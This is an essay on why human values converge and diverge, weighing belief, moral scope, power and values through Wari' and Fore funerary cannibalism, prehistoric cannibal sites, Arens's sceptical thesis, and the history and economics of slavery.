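# Why human values are alike and why they differ: shared brains, slavery, cannibalism and the learning of values

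## The question and what would answer it

Human values are what people want or approve of for their own sake. People in all known periods have had much the same brain, yet some societies ate their dead and many held slaves. Most people alive today condemn both practices. Philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists have long disagreed about how much of what people value comes from the brain they have in common and how much from experience.

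People share some values and differ on others. A Roman landowner buys and sells people and sees nothing wrong with it. Sometime before the 1960s, a villager of the Wari', a people of western Brazil, eats flesh from the roasted body of a dead in-law. A present-day reader condemns the Roman and probably feels sick at the thought of the Wari' meal. Yet all three look after their families and mourn their dead, and none of them would choose to be a slave.

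The Wari' funeral also looks less alien when examined closely. In *Eating Human Beings*, the philosopher Mikel Burley (2016) draws on fieldwork by the anthropologists Beth Conklin and Aparecida Vilaça and describes eating the corpse as a duty of compassion, which the in-laws performed for the dead person and the grieving blood relatives. Conklin's *Against Taste* reports, from the testimony of Wari' elders, that families let the body begin to decay before they roasted it, which made the eating deeply unpleasant. The Wari' found burial horrible, because to them the earth was a cold, damp and dirty place to leave a relative.

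### Practice, value and belief

A practice is what a society does and permits. Eating the dead and burying them are opposite practices, but if Burley is right, both can express the same value, respect for the dead. People can also take part in the same practice for different reasons, so we can't infer what any Roman valued from the fact that the Romans held slaves. One Roman might have kept slaves because he believed they were naturally fit for nothing else, another because he did not care what happened to foreigners, and a third because he saw no other way to run an estate.

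It can be hard to tell a value from a means, even in small things. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describe someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut. He may have come to like the haircut for its own sake, which would be a new value, or he may think it will help him get the admiration he already wanted.

Rigoli, a psychologist, and Lennon, who works on ancient history, separate values from beliefs with a model that computer scientists use for decisions. A choice in this model has two ingredients. The "transition function" holds the person's beliefs about what each act will lead to, and with what probability. The "reward function" attaches a number to each outcome, positive if the person finds it desirable and negative if not. Their example is a child in a kitchen who thinks that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9, and for whom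 the chocolate has a value of 10. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the child. In general:

worth of an act = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome) × (value of the outcome)

Suppose two mourners have identical values (the numbers are invented). Each gives a value of 10 to the dead relative finding rest, 0 to the relative not finding it, and −3 to the unpleasantness of eating a corpse. The first mourner believes that burying the dead brings them to rest with probability 0.9 and that eating them does so with probability 0.2. The second believes the probabilities are 0.2 for burial and 0.9 for eating.

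| | Worth of burying | Worth of eating |
|---|---|---|
| First mourner | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 |
| Second mourner | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 |

The first buries and the second eats. If they exchanged beliefs they would exchange funerals, and neither would have to care about anything new.

In the other kind of case, people share the same beliefs but choose differently because their values differ. Suppose two sisters can each take a job in a distant city or stay near their ageing parents. Both believe that moving gives a 0.8 chance of prosperity and staying gives a 0.1 chance, and both value prosperity at 10. The first sister values being near her parents at 4, and the second values it at 12. Moving is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to each of them. Staying is worth 0.1 × 10 + 4 = 5 to the first, so she goes, and 0.1 × 10 + 12 = 13 to the second, so she stays. They may still choose differently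 however much they learn about the city or the job market.

An observer who sees only people's choices cannot tell whether they differ in their values or only in their beliefs. Any single choice fits many combinations of belief and value, so a list of a society's customs, however long, does not reveal its values. The observer needs separate evidence about what people believe, or a case where their beliefs changed while their values stayed the same.

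Some customs may not divide so neatly. Burley, following Wittgenstein, thinks it is often a mistake to look for the opinion behind a ritual, because the reason people give may be part of the ritual and not its cause. A Wari' mourner who became convinced that soil is harmless might still have recoiled from burial. In the model's terms, burial would then have become bad in itself for that mourner, whatever belief had originally supported the feeling. Rigoli and Lennon propose that learning produces such changes by giving value to outcomes that were once neutral.

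### Three claims that share the word "pluralism"

Someone who calls human values "plural" may mean any of three things. The simplest is that values vary between societies, a factual claim that researchers can try to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines a strong version of this claim, descriptive moral relativism, which holds that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than their agreements. One can accept that values vary without accepting this strong version.

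Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher and historian of ideas, held that there are several ultimate goods, that they often clash, and that they can't be compared on a common scale. Liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice. Monists, who oppose this view, think everything worth having is worth having because of one fundamental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives the example of a monist utilitarian, for whom friendship and knowledge matter only so far as they contribute to something like happiness.

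The remaining claim is relativism, that no moral view is more correct than another. David Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) defines its "meta-ethical" form as the doctrine that there is no single true or most justified morality. On such a view, slavery may be just by the norms of a slave society and unjust by the norms of another, and there is no further question of which norms are correct. Critics object that people would then have no basis for criticising their own culture's conventions. Most relativists reply that such criticism does not need a non-relative foundation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*.

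Differences in values between societies do not entail Berlin's thesis or relativism. Even if every society had different values, a monist could still say that there is one good and that most societies have misunderstood it. Someone who believes in objective moral truth could say that some societies are mistaken, as societies have been about the causes of disease. The Stanford entry on relativism reports that philosophers generally agree that relativism does not follow directly even from the strong descriptive claim, since people might be able to resolve their disagreements by reasoning. The measurements still matter to the philosophy, because the usual arguments for relativism start from disagreement. Berlin's thesis could be true even if all humans valued the same ten things, because those things could still conflict within one person's life.

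Berlin worked hard to distinguish his view from relativism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his model of a relativist is someone who likes coffee white, meets someone who likes it black, and concludes that neither preference is better and that neither person can understand the other. Berlin rejected taking that attitude to human sacrifice. He thought that people can understand one another's values across great distances because those values fall within a "common human horizon", whose limits are set by human nature. Critics have doubted that this distinction holds since at least 1961, when Leo Strauss accused him of relativism. Berlin at times seems to call values objective simply because people pursue them, which is a weak argument because people have also pursued human sacrifice. His defence is stronger where it appeals to human nature, but it then depends on how much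 of human nature is common, which is a factual question.

### What "the same brain" includes

Shared brain architecture means the inborn drives, emotions and learning machinery that nearly all humans have in common. The drives give rise to innate incentives, which are outcomes that people find good or bad without having learned to. Rigoli and Lennon include food, water, sexual partners and pain, along with social motives and curiosity. The learning machinery lets people acquire further incentives from experience and from other people. Rigoli and Lennon assume, but do not test, that the innate incentives are the same in every culture and the acquired ones differ.

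The anatomical evidence supports only a broad similarity between ancient and modern brains. The 2022 paper *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* reports that living human populations largely share a rounded braincase, and it places fossils from the Late Pleistocene in the same modern group, clearly apart from archaic humans. The Late Pleistocene ended nearly 12,000 years ago, long before the Romans of the first century. But a skull preserves little of the brain. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* explains that casts of the inside of fossil braincases retain only some large features of the brain's outer surface, and that even the pattern of its folds is disputed. Skulls therefore make a large difference between ancient and modern brains unlikely, but they cannot show that a Roman felt pity as strongly as people do now.

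We also cannot predict from a shared architecture alone how strong each drive is in a given person, which neutral things will acquire value, or whose pain will matter. We cannot even predict that people will have similar values, because the same learning mechanism may well produce different results from different experiences. To get from the same brain to the same values, we must also assume either that the inborn drives are specific and hard to override, or that human lives are similar in the ways that matter for learning.

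### Why two societies might share a value

Versions of the Golden Rule, the principle that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, appear in the Analects of Confucius, some traditional Buddhist texts and Western traditions. Many otherwise different societies also prohibit lying, stealing and killing. There are four competing explanations for these agreements, and each has different implications.

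- The same inborn drives may lie behind the value. It should then appear in isolated societies as well as connected ones, show itself in children before much teaching, and come back after attempts to train it away.
- Different societies may have faced the same social problem and found the same solution. The value should then follow the problem: a rule against theft should be strong where people store things that others can take, and weak where they do not. A creature with different drives that lived in similar groups ought to arrive at it too.
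- One society may have borrowed the value from another, or both may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Resemblance should then follow trade routes, conquests, missions and language families, and societies outside those networks should lack the value.
- People may have reasoned their way to the same answer. Those who start from different views should then move closer together when they argue and learn more, some of them against their own interest, and they should seldom move back once they have seen the argument.

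The Golden Rule is poor evidence for choosing between these four explanations, because each can account for it. Sympathy is probably inborn, every group has to keep its members from exploiting one another, teachings spread from one society to another, and imagining yourself in another person's place is an obvious way to test a rule.

The Wari' are a clearer example. They now bury all their dead, and the younger generation regards the old funerals as a curiosity. A survey of burial customs today would show them agreeing with the Protestant missionaries who worked to stop the cannibalism. The change followed closer contact with outsiders, epidemics of introduced disease and pressure from the missions, and Burley is explicit that rational argument did not cause it. Treating the Wari' as independent support for burial would therefore count the missionaries' view twice, and the same error can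 distort any statistical comparison of societies.

### Why two societies might differ

Differences in belief come first because they are the easiest to overlook. The first numerical example was one such difference, and real disputes can arise the same way when the two sides disagree about the soul or what happens after death. If a difference in belief is the cause, the dispute should shrink as the two sides come to accept the same facts, and people in different societies who hold the same belief should act alike.

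Societies can also differ in their practices without differing in their values or being wrong about anything. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, notes that they may have to implement the same values in different ways because they live in different conditions. This explanation predicts that a practice will change when conditions do, and that migrants will adopt local practices without feeling that their values have changed.

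Moral scope is the set of beings whose interests a moral rule protects. Two societies can have the same rule but draw its boundary in different places. The Wari' ate their kin with reverence, but they ate enemies killed in war to express scorn. Their boundary seems to have included game animals and excluded enemies. Hunters' families ate a game animal whole, since waste would have insulted its spirit, while warriors took only the head and limbs of a dead enemy. If scope explains a difference, the same people should follow a rule strictly towards some beings and ignore it towards others. Reform should also come when they extend the rule to new beings without otherwise changing it.

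Scope is the weight a person gives to what happens to others when making a choice, so a narrow scope is strictly a fact about values. But it may depend on a belief, such as that foreigners suffer less, and then better information could widen it.

Power can explain why societies differ in a practice, regardless of what most people approve of. Critics of older anthropology complain that it treated cultures as uniform when they typically contain many dissenting voices, and a practice may reflect only the wishes of those able to enforce it. If so, people who gain from the practice will defend it, and people who are harmed by it will resent it, perhaps silently. The practice should also give way soon after the balance of power shifts.

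Medieval serfdom shows how hard it is to tell whether people act on their values or because others have power over them. French lords took a share of the harvest and administered local justice, and a serf who obeyed may simply have feared punishment. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that punishment could also lead the serf to value obedience for its own sake, though they offer this as a hypothetical illustration. After the Black Death cut Europe's population by about a third, peasants gained bargaining power and revolted often in the following decades. Rigoli and Lennon follow historians who see the revolts as a sign of a newly acquired desire for freedom. The shift in power explains the revolts at least as well, because the peasants may have wanted freedom all along and now had a chance of getting it.

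Last, the values themselves may differ, as they did between the two sisters. Philosophers call a moral disagreement fundamental if it would remain even if both sides agreed on all the facts. Wong reports that relativists offer as candidates disputes over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, and sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred. The dispute over sacrifice is the strongest example, since both sides can agree about who will die and who counts and still disagree about what to do. The disputes over animals and the foetus are at least partly about moral scope, and beliefs about the soul often enter into the one over the foetus.

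If values are the cause, the difference should remain when people share the facts, live in similar conditions, protect the same beings and can speak without fear. This is hard to confirm, because a sceptic can always propose another hidden belief, and a relativist can always claim that a stubborn belief is really a value. Researchers can control for the other explanations one at a time and see how much disagreement is left.

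## Cannibalism, from Herodotus to the archaeology of the 2020s

Writers have used funerals to argue about the power of custom since the fifth century BC. In his *History*, Herodotus describes how Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. They said no sum would. Darius then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what they would take to burn theirs, while the Greeks listened through an interpreter. The Callatiae cried out and told him not to speak of such a thing. Herodotus offers the scene as proof that any people, given a free choice among the world's customs, would choose its own, and he quotes the poet Pindar's line that custom is lord of all.

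Pindar's line can be taken to mean that upbringing alone decides what people find unbearable. The story can also be read as showing that the Greeks and the Callatiae refuse for the same reason, because Darius has asked both to dishonour their fathers, and that they disagree only about what dishonours a father.

The story doesn't show which reading is right, because Darius offered money but didn't change anyone's beliefs. The refusals show only that neither people saw its funeral customs as a means to something money could replace.

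According to a note in one English translation of Herodotus, *nomos* in Pindar's original poem meant something closer to the natural law by which the strong prevail over the weak. That sense fits much of the later history. Darius only asked people about their funeral customs, but later rulers used their power to stop the ones they disliked.

### Las Casas and Montaigne

In 1550 and 1551 a council of theologians and jurists met at Valladolid to consider whether Spain could justly make war on the peoples of the Americas before converting them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that it could, partly because human sacrifice and cannibalism broke natural law, the moral rules that reason can discover without revelation. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had been bishop of Chiapas, replied from premises his opponents accepted. He argued that everyone knows by natural reason that there is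 a god, and that people owe their god worship and the most precious thing they have, which is human life. People who have never heard the Gospel and take an idol for the true God may therefore conclude in good faith that they should offer him human lives. Las Casas thought they were wrong about God, but that their error was excusable because all their priests and rulers shared it. He added that a war to rescue the victims would kill far more people than the sacrifices did.

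Las Casas's argument attributes the whole difference between Spaniards and Mexicans to their beliefs rather than their values. It applies to cannibalism only where the eating was part of a sacrifice. Las Casas was also reconstructing the Aztecs' reasoning as their advocate, and he had no way to show that any Aztec priest reasoned like this.

Thirty years later Montaigne, in *Of Cannibals* (1580), wrote about the Tupinambá of the Brazilian coast, who killed and ate prisoners of war. One of his informants was a man in his household who, he says, had lived there for ten or twelve years. Montaigne judges Europeans and the Tupinambá by a single standard, cruelty, although he sounds like a relativist in the essay's famous remark that people call barbarism whatever differs from their own customs. He finds more barbarity in tearing a living man apart by torture than in eating a dead one. According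 to EBSCO's *Of Cannibals by Michel Eyquem de Montaigne*, he thought it worse still that Europeans tortured and burned people in the name of religion.

Montaigne also insists that the Tupinambá ate their prisoners for revenge and not for food, and one detail in the essay supports him. The Portuguese killed their captives by burying them to the waist, shooting them full of arrows and then hanging them. Montaigne says the Tupinambá decided that such experts in wickedness must have a good reason for this method and that it was probably more painful than their own, so they began to adopt it. If they had valued eating enemies for its own sake, they would have had little reason to switch. The anecdote is second-hand, but this kind of evidence helps show whether people value a practice for itself or as a means to something else.

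### Whether the reports are true

Montaigne trusted his informant, but in *The Man-Eating Myth* (1979) the American anthropologist William Arens argued that scholars had trusted such informants for far too long. He looked for societies where cannibalism was an approved custom, leaving aside starvation and isolated crimes. He found many rumours and accusations but "no satisfactory first-hand accounts" (quoted by the History News Network).

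In *Toward a Theory of Peace*, Randall Forsberg reviews Arens's cases. Spanish law allowed slavers to take indigenous people only if their tribe practised cannibalism, so slavers had a motive to claim that people in the Caribbean and Mexico were cannibals. Travellers and missionaries in Brazil wanted to sell books or impress the people who paid for the missions, and later writers copied earlier ones. Arens thought that twentieth-century scientists had watched funerals at which nobody ate the dead and had assumed that the eating took place, and that archaeologists had mistaken reburied or animal-gnawed bones for the remains of meals.

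The suspicion about motives was reasonable. People everywhere accuse their neighbours of eating human flesh, and many accusations that all rest on prejudice are no better evidence than one. But Arens's critics found that he had missed much testimony. He claimed that the documents of the Jesuit missionaries in North America contained no eyewitness description of Iroquois cannibalism. Thomas Abler, a specialist on the Iroquois, found index entries for it in 31 of the 72 volumes. After discounting what warriors might have said as a boast or a slander, he still had first-hand accounts he saw no reason to doubt. Marshall Sahlins published long eyewitness passages on the Aztecs, Maori and Fijians. Ulla Wagner objected that Arens ignored people who said that their own group had practised cannibalism. This seems to me the hardest objection for Arens to answer, since slander does not explain why people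 would say this about themselves.

Forsberg estimates that at least half of simple societies practised some ritual form of cannibalism, but the surveys don't support a figure that high. The German anthropologist Evald Volhard listed 914 cultures in 1939, but he was counting reports of the kind Arens disputed. In 1986, Peggy Reeves Sanday used a standard sample of 186 societies, found enough information to judge 109 of them, and saw evidence of cannibalism in 37. Nobody knows whether the 77 societies she left out resemble the rest.

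Arens (1997) held to his position in *Man is off the menu*. He complained that scholars now admitted the general picture was overdrawn, while each insisted that the people he had studied himself had been cannibals until shortly before he arrived. He also asked why, if cannibals existed, nobody had ever recorded a recipe. But the Wari' ate their dead in spite of the taste, so they had no reason to keep recipes. The timing is unsurprising, because colonial governments usually banned cannibalism before any anthropologist came. Accepting only what scholars observed themselves would also rule out most of what we know about the past.

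### Kuru and the Fore

Many anthropologists thought medical research had settled the dispute. Kuru is a fatal brain disease that once killed large numbers of the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands. Carleton Gajdusek, an American paediatrician, began to study it in 1957 and later won a Nobel prize for showing that it could pass from one person to another. His team came to think that the Fore caught it by eating relatives who had died of it.

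Arens pointed out that Gajdusek had never seen this happen. Gajdusek admitted to Arens in a letter that the photographs in his Nobel lecture, which many people took for cannibalism, showed people eating pork. Mourners also touched the corpses, and that alone might have spread kuru. After people caught a related disease from British cattle, Arens suggested that the Fore might have caught kuru from pigs.

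The course of the epidemic counts against both alternatives. Kuru struck mainly women and children, who did most of the eating. The Fore gave up the feasts around 1960, and people born later did not get the disease, although families still handled their dead and ate pork. The last victims were people old enough to have attended feasts as children.

In 2009, Simon Mead and colleagues reported that a rare variant of the gene for the prion protein, which misfolds in kuru, occurred in healthy people from the area where the epidemic had been worst but in none of the kuru patients they tested. Mice with the variant later proved resistant to infection. This is good evidence that kuru killed enough people to favour those with a protective gene. But such a gene would spread whether people swallowed infected tissue or rubbed it into a cut, so the evidence for eating still comes from the pattern of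 the disease and what the Fore themselves said. Researchers had earlier made a much bolder claim, that prion genes worldwide show the effects of ancient cannibalism, but critics objected that the choice of genetic markers could have produced the pattern.

### What the bones can show

Archaeologists can study bones without relying on anyone's honesty, and they have become much better at interpreting them since 1979. Cut marks show that someone removed the flesh, which mourners might do before a second burial. *Evidence of neolithic cannibalism among farming communities at El Mirador cave* (Saladié, Marginedas and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of cut bones in such burials at 1 to 5 percent at most. Bones cracked open while fresh suggest that someone wanted the marrow. Human tooth marks are the most direct evidence of eating.

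Gough's Cave in Somerset has all of these. *An Upper Palaeolithic engraved human bone associated with ritualistic cannibalism* (Bello, Wallduck and colleagues, 2017) describes the remains of at least six people, including a child of about three. Whoever butchered them also shaped skulls into cups. Someone engraved a zigzag of 87 small cuts on one forearm bone, where no muscle attaches and there was no meat to remove. A break that opened the bone runs through the design, so the engraving was made after the flesh was removed and before the marrow was extracted. Getting food from the bone did not require decorating it, and Bello and colleagues conclude that the engraving was part of a ritual.

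The people of Gough's Cave belonged to the Magdalenian, a hunter-gatherer culture that lasted in Europe from about 23,500 to 13,500 years ago. In *Cannibalism and burial in the late Upper Palaeolithic* (2023), William Marsh and Silvia Bello reviewed 59 Magdalenian sites with human remains and could tell what had happened to the dead at 25. Ten had burials, 13 had signs of cannibalism and two had both. They think cannibalism was an ordinary way of treating the dead because it was so frequent and so similar from site to site.

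Two reports from 2025 lean towards violence instead.

| Site | Age | People (minimum) | Marks | Motive the researchers favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gough's Cave, England | about 14,700 years | 6 | cuts on over 65% of bones, tooth marks on 42% of the fragments from below the skull | funeral rite |
| Maszycka Cave, Poland | about 18,000 years | 10 | signs of butchery on 36 of 63 bones | violence, as a possibility |
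| El Mirador, Spain | about 5,600 to 5,700 years | 11 | cuts on 132 of 650 altered bones, many of them boiled | conflict, "still speculative" |

Maszycka is a Magdalenian site too. In *Evidence of cannibalism 18,000 years ago*, a press release from IPHES, the Catalan institute that led the study, Thomas Terberger argues that people who produced so much art were probably not starving. Francesc Marginedas adds that the bones lay among settlement rubbish, which suggests that nobody treated these dead with respect. But the bones at Gough's Cave also lay among butchered animals, and archaeologists have still interpreted them as funerary. The animals may not have been rubbish to the people who left them, either. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (2026) reports that the dogs at Gough's Cave were treated similarly to the humans after death. Marginedas's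 colleague Palmira Saladié said in Archaeology Magazine's *Evidence of Cannibalism Identified on 18,000-Year-Old Bones From Poland* that it was unclear whether hunger, ritual or fighting led to the cannibalism at Maszycka.

Saladié and colleagues argue by elimination that the cannibalism at El Mirador was part of an attack on a family by its neighbours. A funeral custom should recur, but this looks like a single brief episode. A famine should kill mostly the very young and the very old, but the dead here include older children, teenagers and adults in their prime, much as at known massacre sites of the period. However, the bones show no fatal wounds, and a short famine might leave no archaeological trace.

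So the bones show that the practice Arens doubted did exist, at least in prehistoric Europe. They don't show the motive, because a butcher who loved the dead man would leave much the same cuts as one who hated him. To learn what people valued, we need an account from someone who can say what they felt.

### The Wari' funeral

Conklin's 1995 article *Thus Are Our Bodies, Thus Was Our Custom*, which Forsberg singles out as an excellent ethnography, draws on the accounts of Wari' elders who had taken part in funerals where the dead were eaten. The dead person's closest blood relatives did not eat. They wailed over the body and held it, sometimes for days, while more distant kin gathered, and then asked the in-laws to begin. The in-laws ate small pieces, using splinters of wood to avoid touching the flesh, and continued even when it made them ill. Refusing would have insulted the family.

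The family also burned the dead person's house and belongings and avoided places the person had often visited. The Wari' thought that reminders prolonged grief and that the body was the most painful reminder. One father whose child lay in a grave told Conklin that he kept thinking of the child lying there in the cold. He said that in the old days, when others ate the body, the parents did not dwell on it so much. Burial was therefore cruel to the parents as well as to the dead. The Wari' also believed that the dead could return as white-lipped peccaries, a kind of wild pig, and offer their meat to their living relatives, so they did not see being eaten as degrading to someone they loved.

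Almost every value in this account is familiar, and the view that a visible grave keeps grief alive is not obviously false. But the father's distress wasn't just the result of a mistaken belief that someone could have corrected, since he knew exactly what burial involved and it still hurt him.

The elders were remembering events from decades earlier, and because missionaries had since condemned the custom, they had some reason to stress its tenderness. But the detail about nausea makes their account more credible, since people who wanted to defend the old funerals are unlikely to have invented it.

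The Fore gave similar reasons. They said it was better for the dead to be eaten by people who loved them than by worms and maggots. We can only guess whether anyone at Gough's Cave felt that way.

### Enemies, medicine and hunger

Eating enemies is harder to explain by beliefs alone. Forsberg notes that some warriors expected to gain a dead man's courage or spirit by eating his heart or liver. A warrior who gave up that belief would lose one reason to eat his enemies, but he would not start to care about them. The way the Tupinambá treated prisoners and the Wari' treated the enemies they killed expressed a wish to humiliate people outside the group. Their moral scope differed from that of a modern reader who thinks that prisoners have rights, but not from that of Montaigne's Europe, which also denied its enemies mercy, though it used other methods. If the El Mirador dead were victims of a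 raid, their killers' moral scope excluded their neighbours' children.

Medicinal cannibalism is the opposite case, because belief explains nearly all of it. Montaigne mentions that the physicians of his day used human corpses in remedies, some of which patients swallowed. According to Arens, English apothecaries went on selling dried human body parts and fluids until the early twentieth century. He also retells a story that Mary Wollstonecraft heard in Copenhagen in 1795, that two men had drunk a glass of an executed criminal's blood as a cure for apoplexy. When she objected, a local man asked how she knew that it was not a cure. Like any patient, the drinkers wanted to get well, and they would presumably have had no interest in the blood if they hadn't believed it could cure them. They didn't think of themselves as eating anyone. The psychologist Karl Duncker later used the term "situational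 meaning" for what people take themselves to be doing when they perform an act.

The story shows, as Arens intends, that Europeans notice cannibalism only in strangers. But Wollstonecraft heard about the men drinking from someone she considered truthful and did not see it herself. Arens rejects this kind of evidence when the people accused are Brazilian.

People who eat human flesh to survive usually feel the same aversion to it as those who later judge them. Survivors of a 1972 air crash in the Andes lived on the bodies of the dead for about 70 days. Forsberg observes that the public has generally accepted survival cannibalism when the victims were already dead. When shipwrecked sailors from the *Mignonette* killed a companion for food in 1884, a British court sentenced them to death, and Queen Victoria reduced the sentence to six months in prison. The judges and the sailors disagreed about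 what hunger can excuse, but hardly at all about the value of a life. Chinese histories record that during a siege in 594 BC, families exchanged children before eating them because parents could not bring themselves to eat their own.

Hunger may also contribute to customary cannibalism. In Sanday's sample, as Forsberg reports it, 49 percent of the simplest societies with some food shortage had the custom, compared with 18 percent of those with ample food. Scarcity cannot be the whole cause, since about half of the societies with shortages did not practice cannibalism.

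### How fast the customs ended

Sustained peaceful contact between the Wari' and outsiders began in the mid-1950s. Epidemics killed more than half of them, and the survivors depended on missionaries and government agents for food and medicine. By the end of the 1960s they were burying their dead instead of eating them. The Fore gave up cannibalism about as quickly under Australian rule, as did the neighbouring Gimi, whose region the Australians "violently 'pacified'", in the words of Dissent's *All for One and One for All*.

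Forsberg thinks that customary cannibalism ended when the reasons for it faded, after which it became unthinkable. Among the Wari', however, the practice stopped first, and decades later some of the people who had taken part still thought the old way kinder. The speed of the change is evidence of how much pressure the outsiders could apply, but very weak evidence of what the Wari' had come to value.

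The next generation is better evidence for the influence of experience. Its members grew up with graves and don't share their grandparents' horror of them. Genes cannot change that much in a few decades, so something in their lives must explain the difference. It might be familiarity or belief, and nobody has separated the two. If it is familiarity, the horror of burial is an acquired incentive that the young never developed. Belief could matter because many Wari' became Christians, and a Christian does not expect the dead to come back as peccaries.

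The Greeks recoiled from eating the dead, the Callatiae from burning them and the Wari' from burying them, so the brain does not fix which funerals people will find horrible. People in the same society can also learn different attitudes. Gimi women ate men killed in battle, while Gimi men stayed away from the feasts and regarded them as proof of women's savagery. But these cases do not show that experience can teach people just any reaction. The Wari' grew up with their funerals and approved of them, yet they still gagged on decaying flesh and followed the custom despite their disgust.

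In the Natural History Museum's *Archaeological analysis identifies oldest evidence of cannibalism as a funerary practice*, Marsh explains the spread of burial across Ice Age Europe as one population replacing another, rather than cannibals changing their customs. The DNA in Marsh and Bello's review, which covers few people, links the eaten bodies to one ancestry and the buried ones to another. The ancestry need not have caused the custom, since children inherit their parents' genes and also learn funeral customs from them.

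The European trade in remedies made from human bodies ended without a conquest or the arrival of a new population. Apothecaries were still selling these remedies more than three centuries after Montaigne wrote. Their customers wanted to be well throughout that time, but their opinion of the medicine probably changed, far more slowly than the Wari' changed their funerals.

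## Slavery, from general acceptance to general condemnation

Slavery was more widespread than cannibalism and is much better documented. The sociologist Orlando Patterson compared 66 slaveholding societies in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). According to The New York Review of Books, he drew them from the anthropologist George Murdock's sample of 186 cultures, which Sanday also searched for cannibalism, and included only slaveholding societies with enough data to analyse. So at least 35 percent of the sample held slaves.

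A count of societies understates how many people lived with slavery, because it gives a band of foragers the same weight as the Roman Empire. Patterson writes that every region of the world has had slavery at some time, and that probably every group of people has slaves or slaveholders among its ancestors. He adds that slavery was firmly established in all the great early centres of civilisation, and that it grew in the periods modern Westerners regard as high points of their history.

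Patterson defines slavery by domination rather than ownership. The master rules the slave by violence, and the slave is "natally alienated", or socially dead, having lost the claims on parents, children and ancestors that other people have by birth. A broad definition is useful because slaves did such different work. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of the British Empire, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that in the Middle East and much of Asia masters often used slaves for sex or as loyal servants of the ruler, rather than to produce wealth.

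The historian Vincent Brown (2009) objects that scholars have relied too much on the idea of social death. He describes a funeral aboard the slave ship *Hudibras* that the captives used to rebuild ties with one another. Masters tried to cut their slaves off from every relationship but did not fully succeed.

### Free land and scarce labour

Many societies in Murdock's sample had no slaves, and the best-known explanation is economic. Nieboer's survey of slavery among non-state peoples, *Slavery as an Industrial System* (1910), and the economist Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) make similar arguments. According to *The Economics of Slavery in the Eighteenth-Century Cape Colony* (Green, 2013), both hold that slavery is likely where land is abundant and labour is short.

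Suppose one worker grows 10 sacks of grain a year, and a slave costs the owner 6 sacks a year in food, guarding and a share of the purchase price (the numbers are invented).

| | Lowest wage a free worker accepts | Left for a landowner who hires | Left for a landowner who keeps a slave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can take new land | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Others own all the land, and many people need work | 5 | 5 | 4 |

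Where land is free, a worker can clear a plot and keep his whole harvest, so he won't work for anyone who pays less, and a landowner who hires him makes nothing. The landowner can live off someone else's work only by stopping that person from leaving. Once all the land has owners, people without land have to compete for jobs, and wages fall. Hiring then brings in more than slaveholding does, and the landowner no longer has to pay for guards. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who don't work can never all exist together, though any two of the three can.

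Fenske (2012), in *Does land abundance explain African institutions?*, tested a version of this on a worldwide sample of societies. Slavery occurred where the land was good and the population was neither very sparse nor very dense. The upper limit fits Nieboer and Domar's theory, since labour is cheap where the population is dense. The lower limit may reflect how little a very sparse population produces beyond its own needs. The model explained differences between regions but not within them, perhaps because neighbouring societies influenced one another's institutions. In the version published in 2013, Fenske was more cautious and only discussed whether the correlations support the theory.

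Domar saw that the Black Death was a difficulty for his theory. It left western Europe with far more land per worker, so serfdom should have tightened there, but it weakened. In Russia, where the state gained new land in the sixteenth century, serfdom did tighten, because the government helped landlords stop peasants from leaving. We can use the ratio of land to labour to work out when landowners would gain by using force, but not whether they have enough power to do it.

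The end of slavery fits the theory even less well. The United States and Brazil both still had a great deal of open land when they freed their slaves, so the economic reason for slavery remained.

### What free people said about it

People can have an interest in owning slaves without approving of slavery, but Aristotle did approve. In the *Politics* he argued that some people are slaves by nature, because they can follow reasoning but cannot reason well enough to direct their own lives. He thought they were better off with a master. He also considered slaves necessary, and wrote that masters would not need them if shuttles could weave by themselves.

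Aristotle was answering unnamed critics who held that only convention makes one man a slave and another free, and that slavery is unjust because it rests on force. He conceded that war can enslave people who are not natural slaves, and that nature often fails to give slaves and free men different bodies. Later in the *Politics* he recommended that masters offer all slaves their freedom as a reward, which is odd advice if slavery is good for them.

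One critic we can name is Alcidamas, a teacher of rhetoric in the fourth century BC. An ancient commentator preserves his statement that God left everyone free and nature has made no one a slave. It comes from a speech in support of the Messenians, Greeks who had recently escaped Spartan rule. The rest of the speech is lost, so we cannot tell whether he objected to all slavery or only to the enslavement of Greeks.

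Roman lawyers could justify slavery without Aristotle's theory. Christopher Brown told Wiblin that a long Latin legal tradition held that slavery violated natural law but was legitimate under the law of nations, the customs that human societies share. Stoic writers said that a master could enslave the body but not the spirit. Many people around the Mediterranean regarded slavery as a misfortune, since anyone could end up on the losing side of a war. People who held these views recognized that something was wrong with being a slave, but none of the views led anyone to propose abolishing slavery.

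Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, went much further in a sermon on Ecclesiastes in about 380. He asked what price could buy a person made in the image of God, and argued that God had given humans authority over animals but not over each other. He condemned slaveholding itself, not just the cruelty of some masters. But he did not ask the emperor to change the law, and no movement followed. So a good argument against slavery existed some 1,400 years before any large campaign to end it, which suggests that if people reasoned their way to abolition, they needed more than the argument.

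Most early objections were narrower than Gregory's. Christians in western Europe came to think that they should not enslave other Christians, and Islamic law forbade Muslims to enslave other Muslims. According to Christopher Brown, some Muslim rulers south of the Sahara got around this rule by declaring that their captives were not true Muslims. Las Casas defended the peoples of the Americas against enslavement, but early in his career he had recommended bringing in African slaves to replace them, which he later bitterly regretted.

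### Whose values?

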